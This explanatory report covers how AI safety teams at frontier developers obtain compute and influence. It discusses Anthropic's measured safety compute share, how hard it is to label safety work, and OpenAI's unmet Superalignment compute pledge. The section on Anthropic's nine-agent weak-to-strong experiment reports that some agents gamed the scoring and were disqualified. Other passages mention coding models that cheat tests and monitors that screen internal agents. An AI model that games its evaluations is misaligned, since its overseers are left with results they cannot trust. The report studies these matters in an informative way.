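# How safety teams gain access to compute and influence inside AI developers

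## What do safety teams need compute for, and who decides what they get?

A safety team at an AI company works mainly to make the company's models less likely to cause harm, to test them for danger, or to build safeguards around them. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all employ such staff. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safety researchers depend on their employer for chips to run experiments and for a say in what it trains and releases.

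Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in chips, chip-hours or money. It is Anthropic's largest expense. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, and Anthropic probably had a million or more. Both companies rent most of their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

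Developers use chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine a model's output. Running a trained model is called inference, whether a customer or an employee sends the request. Research compute is the computing power used for research and development instead of for customers. It includes a good deal of inference, because researchers run models to study them and to write code.

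Capability research aims to make models more capable, and includes training new ones. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, or to find out whether they would. The two overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research makes models more capable.

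### What drives the need

As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token (a word or a piece of one) and about 6N to train on it. The compute a safety experiment needs therefore grows with the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of runs.

Alignment training changes a model's behaviour so that the model does what its developer intends. A single run usually needs far less compute than the original training, because it uses much less text. The compute adds up because researchers try many variants of a method and repeat each with different random starting points to see whether a gain is real. They can use much less compute by working on small models, but the results may not hold on large ones.

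Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers record the model's internal activity while it processes text, then often train a second model to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. Both steps take more compute when the model is larger or researchers examine more of its layers. The work also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies keep secret for their best models, so an outside group could not study those models this way even with plenty of chips.

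Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for instance, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. Most of their compute goes to inference. Testers set many tasks and allow many attempts at each, since one failure proves little, and they sometimes train the model further to reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Harder tasks tend to require longer runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months, so a test suite that was demanding last year may be too easy now. The need for compute peaks shortly before each release, because the finished model doesn't exist until then, and the company wants chips for the launch at the same time.

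Monitoring models in use is different because the compute it needs grows with traffic. Typically a smaller model checks customers' requests and the main model's answers, and flags or blocks some of them. If the monitor has a tenth of the main model's parameters and processes every token once, it adds roughly a tenth to the compute needed to serve customers, for as long as the service runs. A company could reasonably count that as a product expense rather than safety research, which makes it harder to measure how much compute safety gets.

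### An example: nine agents and one safety problem

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows what a small piece of alignment research costs. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more able than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small, openly available models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

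PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 64.6 percent has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4 percent has recovered 0.97.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, then ran in parallel for five days. They generated ideas, trained models, shared findings and code through a forum, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a score. After 800 cumulative agent-hours, their best score was 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same figures and reports a cost of about $18,000 for tokens and model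 training, or $22 per agent-hour. This excludes the time of the people who built the set-up.

Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked 112 hours over seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to devise new ones. Anthropic also chose a problem with a single objective score, which most safety problems lack. Some agents exploited flaws in the scoring. On mathematics questions, one agent bypassed the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer, which was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

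The results carried over only partly to other settings. On data the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while another strong method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, below another at 0.93, so the trial may not have tested the best candidate. This is all a company's account of its own product, though the code and data are public and outsiders can repeat the small-model part.

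Small experiments like this one are cheap for a frontier developer. At the rate given in its prospectus, Anthropic spends $18,000 on compute in about half a minute. The models were small enough that each training run took under two hours. The same search on a commercial model would cost many times more, and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is a reason to think that some safety questions need to be studied on models of that size.

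Agents also change what limits safety research. Wen and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck today, because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. Where that is true, more compute helps little. Agents that can run projects by themselves turn compute directly into research, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a company could in principle run thousands in parallel. A thousand agents at $22 an hour would cost about $190 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its early 2026 rate, assuming only small models are used.

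Adding more agents does not bring a proportional gain. When the researchers gave all nine the same open brief, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress than when each had a different starting point. People must still design the tests and check the results, and Anthropic expects checking to become the main constraint. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If this kind of work spreads, a safety team's output will depend more on its chip allocation than it did when people ran every experiment.

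### How a company divides its chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan distinguishes three uses of a frontier developer's compute: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan points out that all three compete for the same chips, so compute used for safety research neither earns revenue nor produces a stronger model. Capability spillover reduces this tradeoff slightly, since some safety work also improves the product.

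Anthropic's own description fits that picture. In its registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus), as quoted by Gan, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible means interchangeable, so a chip used to serve customers today can run an experiment tomorrow. According to this description, safety researchers have no chips of their own unless somebody assigns them.

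In practice, chips are not fully interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one kind often needs rework before it runs well on another. The company also warns investors that it could be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change.

A developer's total compute is hard to change quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports, and pays more per unit when it has to add some at short notice. Within a quarter, a larger allocation for one team therefore mostly comes out of someone else's. The company also states that customers want more compute than it can supply, so it can see what sales it gives up for each hour of chip time spent on a safety experiment, while the experiment's benefit is much harder to put in dollars.

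With sums this large, a company's leadership has to decide how to split compute between customers and research. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides. Its accounts show that serving paying customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, but they do not separate safety research from capability research within the remainder. Google DeepMind's share also depends on its parent company, which has other uses for the same chips. Epoch AI cites Google as saying that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with internal services such as recommender systems.

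After that split, the company decides which teams and projects get the research chips. This second decision matters most to an individual safety researcher and is harder to observe from outside, since a company can publish its total spending without revealing whose requests it turned down. Some of the kinds of work described above are better placed to compete for chips than others. A dangerous-capability test has a deadline, and a release may depend on it. The compute needed for monitoring can be calculated from the traffic. A long-term interpretability project has neither a deadline nor an easily calculated need, so its request is easier to postpone, particularly when a large training run is waiting for the same hardware. A standing allocation would protect such a project from losing out to others every week, though it could also leave chips idle whenever the team was not ready to use them.

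### Formal and informal influence

Safety staff can affect these decisions, and decisions about the models themselves, in two ways. The first is formal influence, which rests on a rule. The company may require a safety team's sign-off before a release decision (whether, when and with what limits to put a model into use), give the team a direct line to the board, reserve a compute budget for it, or empower a named person to stop a training run. Many of these rules appear in a company's safety framework, its published document on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release.

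Informal influence works through advice, persuasion and reputation. A researcher whose earlier warnings proved right, or whose tools the product engineers use every day, may get compute and be listened to even if no rule requires it. Informal influence can achieve more than a formal right because safety teams can use it early, while plans are still open. But they may lose it when a sympathetic executive leaves, and a team that relies on goodwill has a reason to choose carefully which objections it raises.

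The strength of a formal right depends largely on who can overrule the person who holds it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects part of the board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as giving the founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, and as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

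A safety team that must approve a model needs compute to run tests that provide evidence about it. If the company gives the team the power to approve models but not enough compute or time to test them, the team must either approve a model it knows little about or delay the launch without results to justify doing so.

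## How much of a company's compute and staff goes to safety?

Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of the compute it used for research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. That is perhaps 4 percent of all its compute, including the chips that serve customers. No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable measurement. In an outside count covering four companies, about 3 percent of employees worked on safety. All of these figures depend heavily on which work is classified as safety.

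### Anthropic's sample week

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The post also reports how much of Anthropic's research Claude performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore matter in a coordinated slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

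According to the post, as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, safety work took about 6 percent of all the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute used for research and development that AI itself carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same shares and dates the sample week to 13–20 July.

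Because AI-driven research is part of all research, the two figures together reveal a little about the rest. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven research used, and *s* the safety share, in percent, of the remaining research compute. Then

6 = 12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

If AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the remainder was 4 percent. Since that share cannot be negative, AI-driven research can have used at most about half of research compute. A plausible reason why safety's share was 12 percent in AI-driven research but 6 percent overall is that people, not agents, launch the largest training runs, which are capability research and add a great deal to the total.

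Press reports disagree about these numbers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. That phrase is too broad, since it would include the chips serving customers, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12 percent to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would have nothing to do with safety. But Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Business Today and Mint all describe the 12 percent as a safety share, so that reading is more likely.

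Gan notes that the measurement relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic doesn't ordinarily keep such accounts. According to its registration statement, which Gan quotes, the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Presumably someone had to sort that week's jobs into categories for this measurement, and there are no earlier weeks to compare it with.

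One week can also be unusual. Tests for dangerous capabilities bunch up before a release, which would raise the safety share. A large training run would lower it even if the safety teams did the same work as before. For example, if they use 6 of 100 units of compute and a new run adds 50 units to the total, their share drops from 6 to 4 percent.

Anthropic warns against reading safety's share of compute as a measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, according to the company, safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Business Today adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. This matters for judging how well safety researchers do at getting compute. If large training runs took 60 of every 100 units of research compute, only 40 would be left for experiments, and safety's 6 units would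 be 15 percent of those. Anthropic has not published the split between training runs and experiments, so the real figure could be well above or below 15 percent.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check the numbers. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would have access to internal data and monitor measurements such as these. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already done a separate review of the speed of the company's progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw sensitive internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted a good deal of the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

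### From research compute to all compute

Converting the 6 percent into a share of all Anthropic's compute requires knowing how much of that compute goes to research. The registration statement, which the company filed publicly on 26 October 2026, gives only limits on that amount. Tom's Hardware reports that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. That is at most 27 percent, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier.

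The other 73 percent covers training and research, but also free use of Claude and use by Anthropic's own staff for all sorts of work. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Gan cites an outside estimate that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The table applies the 6 percent to each of these shares.

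| Assumed research share of all compute | What the assumed share includes | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Research and development, at the 2025 estimate | 3.6% | about $320 million |
| 66% | Training, research and internal use | 4.0% | about $360 million |
| 73% | Everything except paying customers | 4.4% | about $390 million |

These research shares are illustrative. The 73 percent is certainly too high as a measure of research, because it counts serving free users as research. The safety share covers a week in July, while the spending shares cover 2025 or January to June 2026. The safety share is also a share of chip time, and the accounts are in dollars. If safety teams ran more of their experiments on older, cheaper hardware than other teams did, their share of spending would be lower than their share of chip time.

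Even so, the result gives an idea of scale. Around $360 million in six months is about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the same period, and about 20,000 times the reported cost of the nine-agent experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. The result is also a little below the starting assumption in Gan's economic model, in which 5 percent of a developer's compute goes to safety research. That 5 percent is a scenario assumption and doesn't come from any company's records.

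This calculation excludes some safety spending, notably the monitoring of customers' requests. If monitoring adds a tenth to the compute needed to serve paying customers, and those customers account for 27 percent of all compute, it uses about 2.5 percent of the total. Adding that to the 4 percent would raise the safety share by more than half. How much Anthropic spends on such monitoring is not public. According to Gan, the registration statement also says that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited the availability of new models while its safety measures caught up. Such delays cost the company revenue, which a share of compute does not measure.

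A safety team's share of compute is also a poor guide to whether it has more compute than it used to. On Tom's Hardware's estimates, the part of Anthropic's compute spending that went to training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A safety team that had 6 percent of that part in 2025 and then doubled its compute could run twice as many experiments, but its share would have fallen to about 2.4 percent. Whether the team is better off depends on what it is trying to do. Twice the compute makes it easier to study a model of fixed size, but it may still be harder to keep up with models that grow every year and with a capability side that has five times as much to spend as before.

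### Why the label is hard to apply

An auditor can easily verify a company's total compute from its contracts, invoices and data centers. Gan points to research showing that cloud providers can also see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder because both involve training and running models, often the same ones. The auditor would have to look at what the researchers wanted to find out.

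A company could decide what counts as safety research in at least three ways: by the team that ran the job, by the purpose the researchers stated, or by the effect the work turned out to have. Take a training run that penalises a coding model for cheating, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. This makes the model both more honest and more useful to the programmers who pay for it. If the company goes by team, the run is safety research if the alignment group ran it and capability research if the product group did, though the computation is identical. If it goes by purpose, the answer depends on what the researchers wrote when they requested the chips. If it goes by effect, the run may count as both, and the company won't know until later.

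Tests for dangerous capabilities are similarly hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. Developers can use a set of hacking tasks to judge whether a model is too risky to release, but capability researchers can use the same results to find the model's weaknesses, and the tasks may end up as training material for the next model. Weak-to-strong supervision is also hard to classify, because a method that gets good performance from poor training signals would help anyone training a model.

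A company therefore needs a rule for counting mixed work, and the choice of rule can change the result a lot. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, which is why the company calls its estimate conservative. Suppose that in one week 6 percent of research compute went to work that was mainly about safety and another 8 percent to work that served both purposes equally. The safety share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 10 percent if the mixed work is split evenly, and 14 percent if everything with a safety purpose counts. Anthropic hasn't said how much of its compute was mixed, so outsiders can't tell how conservative its estimate is. A rival that published 12 percent under the most generous rule might be devoting a smaller share of its compute to safety than Anthropic.

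Shared costs also make safety's share hard to measure. An interpretability team can only study a frontier model after the company has spent a large sum training it. If that training counts entirely as capability research, the safety work looks cheap. Charging part of it to the safety team would increase safety's share without giving the team any more chips. Filtering training data is also hard to classify. A developer may remove material about biological weapons, which takes a modest amount of compute, and then train on what remains. Counting the whole training run as safety would be odd, but the filtering only has an effect because of the run.

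It is also unclear how Anthropic classified the monitoring of its own agents. An automated monitor screens every action the agents take on the company's main internal platform before it happens, and a second system goes through records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for closer review. Most definitions of safety work would include this monitoring, but Anthropic also needs it to let some 30,000 agents do research and engineering at the same time, so one could equally call it overhead for capability research.

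A company that wants to look careful has a reason to label more work as safety, and a researcher who needs chips has a reason to describe a project as whichever kind has spare capacity. Anthropic's tie rule counters the first incentive, but the company still did the sorting itself, including the borderline cases.

### What is known about other developers

OpenAI's best-known promise of compute for safety is its 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, but the pledge doesn't show how much its safety teams used. Gan cites one outside estimate that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and another that it made up about half in 2025. Neither estimate separates safety from other research. Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to those totals would be a guess, since nothing suggests that the two companies divide their research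 alike.

No figure appears to be public for the share of compute that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI uses or has pledged for safety. Analysts can estimate a company's total compute from chip sales, power use and financial reports, but these sources don't show what researchers used the chips for. Even the total used for frontier AI is uncertain at Google and Meta, which also need chips for their other businesses. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish figures like its own. According to Business Today, Anthropic admits that there is no standard method yet, so the first such figures would probably not be comparable.

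### Counting people

Staff numbers are a useful check because some safety work needs people more than chips. In March 2026 Glass.ai, a firm that gathers data on companies from the open web, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at four AI companies, or at most 3.4 percent. The companies objected. An outside count can miss the many people who test models or build safeguards under general titles such as "research engineer". It can also include people whose "safety" jobs involve moderating content or handling users' complaints, which has little to do with research on how models behave.

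The 3.4 percent figure depends on which employees are included in the total. AI companies employ salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants, and they hire more of them as revenue grows. A company could lower the percentage by doubling its sales force, without moving anyone out of safety. If 4,000 of the 11,000 employees worked on research, the 373 safety staff would be more than 9 percent of the researchers. Because the 3.4 percent is a share of all staff at four companies and Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute at one, comparing them doesn't show that safety staff have more than their share of chips.

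It would help to compare safety's share of research staff with its share of research compute at the same company. If safety researchers were 10 percent of the research staff and had 6 percent of the research compute, each would have, on average, about 57 percent as much compute as a capability researcher. Part of that gap would come from large training runs, which don't belong to any individual, and part might come from the kind of work safety researchers choose to do. Anthropic has not published the staff share this calculation needs.

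Head counts may soon be even less informative. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents used the same amount of compute, a 12 percent safety share would mean about 3,600 were working on safety at any one time, nearly ten times the number of people Glass.ai found at four companies. Agents surely differ in how much compute they use, and an agent is not equivalent to a researcher. But a staff count would not show the difference between a safety team of twenty people with thousands of agents and a team of twenty without them.

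### Counting papers

Papers are the easiest thing for outsiders to count, but safety's share of a company's papers is a poor substitute for data on staff or compute, mainly because companies choose what to publish. They have good reason to keep quiet about methods that make their models more capable. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Safety findings are easier to share because they give away less to competitors and improve the company's reputation.

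Safety's share of a company's published papers can grow while its resources stay the same. A company that publishes 20 safety papers and 180 others has a safety share of 10 percent. If it keeps 100 of the others secret, the share rises to 20 percent, though every researcher is doing the same work as before. Paper counts can also understate safety work, because much of what safety teams do, such as testing a model before release or maintaining a monitor, never becomes a paper. A company that moved people from open-ended research to this kind of work would appear to be cutting back on safety.

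Papers also vary widely in how much compute and staff time they take. An experiment on small models that needs little of either counts as one publication, as does an interpretability study of a commercial model. Many papers have university co-authors, who may have done most of the work on their own machines.

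## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team not get the compute it was promised?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to lead research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised that research a fifth of the compute the company had at the time. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later said it received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI turned down requests for more chips and dissolved the team after ten months. The company maintains that it is keeping the pledge, which it says covers safety work across the whole business.

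### The pledge

OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. The company coined the term "superalignment" for the problem of getting superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than humans, to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the team and solve the core technical problems within four years. Their plan depended on compute because they wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

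OpenAI makes the promise twice in its announcement, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it says it is starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it has "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it says it is dedicating the 20 percent over the next four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" there, but adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

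Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for The New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered their article on 6 April 2026, and thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes its passages on Superalignment. Farrow and Marantz write that Altman had talked of endowing a prize, then in the spring of 2023 began to argue for an in-house team. They write that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his comment at the time that 20 percent "is not a small amount" and reports that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one. The pledge therefore helped OpenAI keep and recruit researchers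 before the company had given the team any chips.

### What 20 percent could mean

The words "secured to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to 20 percent of the compute it had already secured by July 2023. Early coverage made this limit unclear. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have until 2027.

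The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute on the day of the pledge, where a unit might be a thousand chips, and its total compute doubled every year. The table shows how many units the research would have each year under three readings of the pledge, and what percentage of the company's total compute that would be.

| Year | OpenAI's stock | A fifth of the 2023 stock, kept for four years | A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread over four years | A fifth of the current stock |
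|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Second | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Third | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 80 (20%) |
| Fourth | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 160 (20%) |

A fifth of the current stock would give researchers fifteen times as much chip time over the four years as a fifth of the 2023 stock spread evenly across that period. The two readings consistent with the words "secured to date" still differ by a factor of four.

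*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never gave it a clear way to calculate the figure. The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the illustration, a team that received 1 unit a year for three years would be due 17 units in the fourth, when they would make up about 2 percent of OpenAI's stock. OpenAI could then technically have kept its promise without ever devoting much more than 2 percent of its compute to the problem.

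There was a reasonable case for starting with little compute, since the plan called for vast amounts only once an automated researcher existed, and in 2023 none did. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have given the team a schedule for receiving more, so Leike could not plan for a large allocation later or show that OpenAI had fallen behind.

### The refused requests

Kahn's Fortune article of 21 May 2024 draws on about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They told him OpenAI never set the 20 percent aside. The team instead received a much smaller amount through the regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but according to these people, OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief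 technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Four sources gave Farrow and Marantz the 1 to 2 percent estimate two years later. One researcher on the team also told them that most of its compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

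These are recollections by people with a grievance, and no usage records are public. The sources are anonymous in both publications, so some people may have spoken to both. It is unclear whether the 1 to 2 percent refers to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to the larger amount it had later. Even if the stock had already doubled to 200 units, 1 to 2 percent would be 2 to 4 units, less than the 5 a year that an even spread would have provided. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI was keeping its pledge only if it meant to supply most of the compute near the end of the pledge period.

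The team still had a lot of compute in absolute terms. If 20 percent of the total was worth a billion dollars, 1 to 2 percent was worth $50 million to $100 million over the same period, or $2 million to $4 million for each of the team's roughly 25 members. The team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic's nine agents later worked on. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

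The refusals alone don't show that OpenAI treated safety researchers worse than other teams, which presumably wanted more chips too. The company has not published how often it turned those teams down. But OpenAI had publicly promised this team compute, and the promise seems to have made little difference. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is accurate, an executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not expect the company to keep its promise, so the problem went beyond a shortage in one quarter.

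### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Altman returned as chief executive after the staff rebelled and Microsoft, a major investor, joined the talks about a new board. Sutskever lost his board seat but remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and played no further part in directing the team.

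Five of those sources said access to compute got worse after the crisis. They thought Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its allocation. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the beginning. Leike's public comments suggest a decline. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and that its research was getting harder to do.

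Both accounts could be true, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and had even fewer after losing Sutskever as its advocate, but they point to different causes. If the five are right, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's informal influence, despite the public promise. If the sixth is right, Sutskever could not obtain the compute even as a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, and his loss of influence explains at most part of the shortage. Dated records of the requests and refusals would settle the question.

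Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same week and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Leike's public complaints included the shortage of compute. Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, saying in an October 2025 deposition that he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He then founded Safe Superintelligence. His departure is therefore weak evidence about whether the team lacked compute, though the team lost the person best placed to ask for compute.

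OpenAI presented the change as a better way to organise the work. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future, more powerful ones safe. That changed the purpose of the work as well as its structure, because OpenAI had pledged the compute for research on future systems.

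Later that month OpenAI announced a safety and security committee with Altman as a leader. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) describes it as having the same job as the old team. That seems doubtful, since the committee's first task was to review the company's processes and policies, which requires no experiments and hardly any compute.

### OpenAI's later reading of the pledge

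On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was. The senators left out the words "secured to date" from OpenAI's commitment, so they were asking about a larger promise than the one it had made.

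Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold the 20 percent promise "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (LatestLY, 2024).

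Altman's version drops the announcement's limit to compute secured by July 2023, which makes the promise sound bigger. It also widens the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which makes the promise much easier to keep. A company could then count training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release and monitoring its users toward the promise.

The announcement gives Altman's reading some support. In it, OpenAI promises the compute to the effort to solve the alignment problem and expects many teams to contribute. The announcement does not state that the Superalignment team alone would control the 20 percent.

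The rest of the announcement counts against Altman's reading. OpenAI describes the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and other risks. If the 20 percent had also covered that existing work, the pledge might have required little new compute, and it would have been odd to announce it alongside a new team and a call for applicants. Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, clearly expected his team to get much more than it did. Murati's reported answer to him is also hard to square with Altman's reading. If she had thought other safety teams were using the compute, she could have told Leike so instead of calling the commitment unrealistic.

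The wording best supports a reading between the two, in which OpenAI promised the compute to research on aligning superintelligence, most of it presumably for the Superalignment team but some for other groups working on the same problem. To show that it kept this promise, the company would have to identify those groups and publish how much compute they used. It has until July 2027, when the four years end.

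### What the trial added

In spring 2026 several of the people involved testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-making company. Sutskever told the court on 11 May that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about the company's shift towards products and the closing of two safety teams, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. She conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

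The reported testimony supports the claim that OpenAI's priorities changed, but it doesn't appear to address the 20 percent pledge, and it doesn't help establish how many chips the team received. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about promises Musk said OpenAI had made to him as a donor, so the outcome doesn't vindicate the company on the compute pledge.

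### The teams that came after

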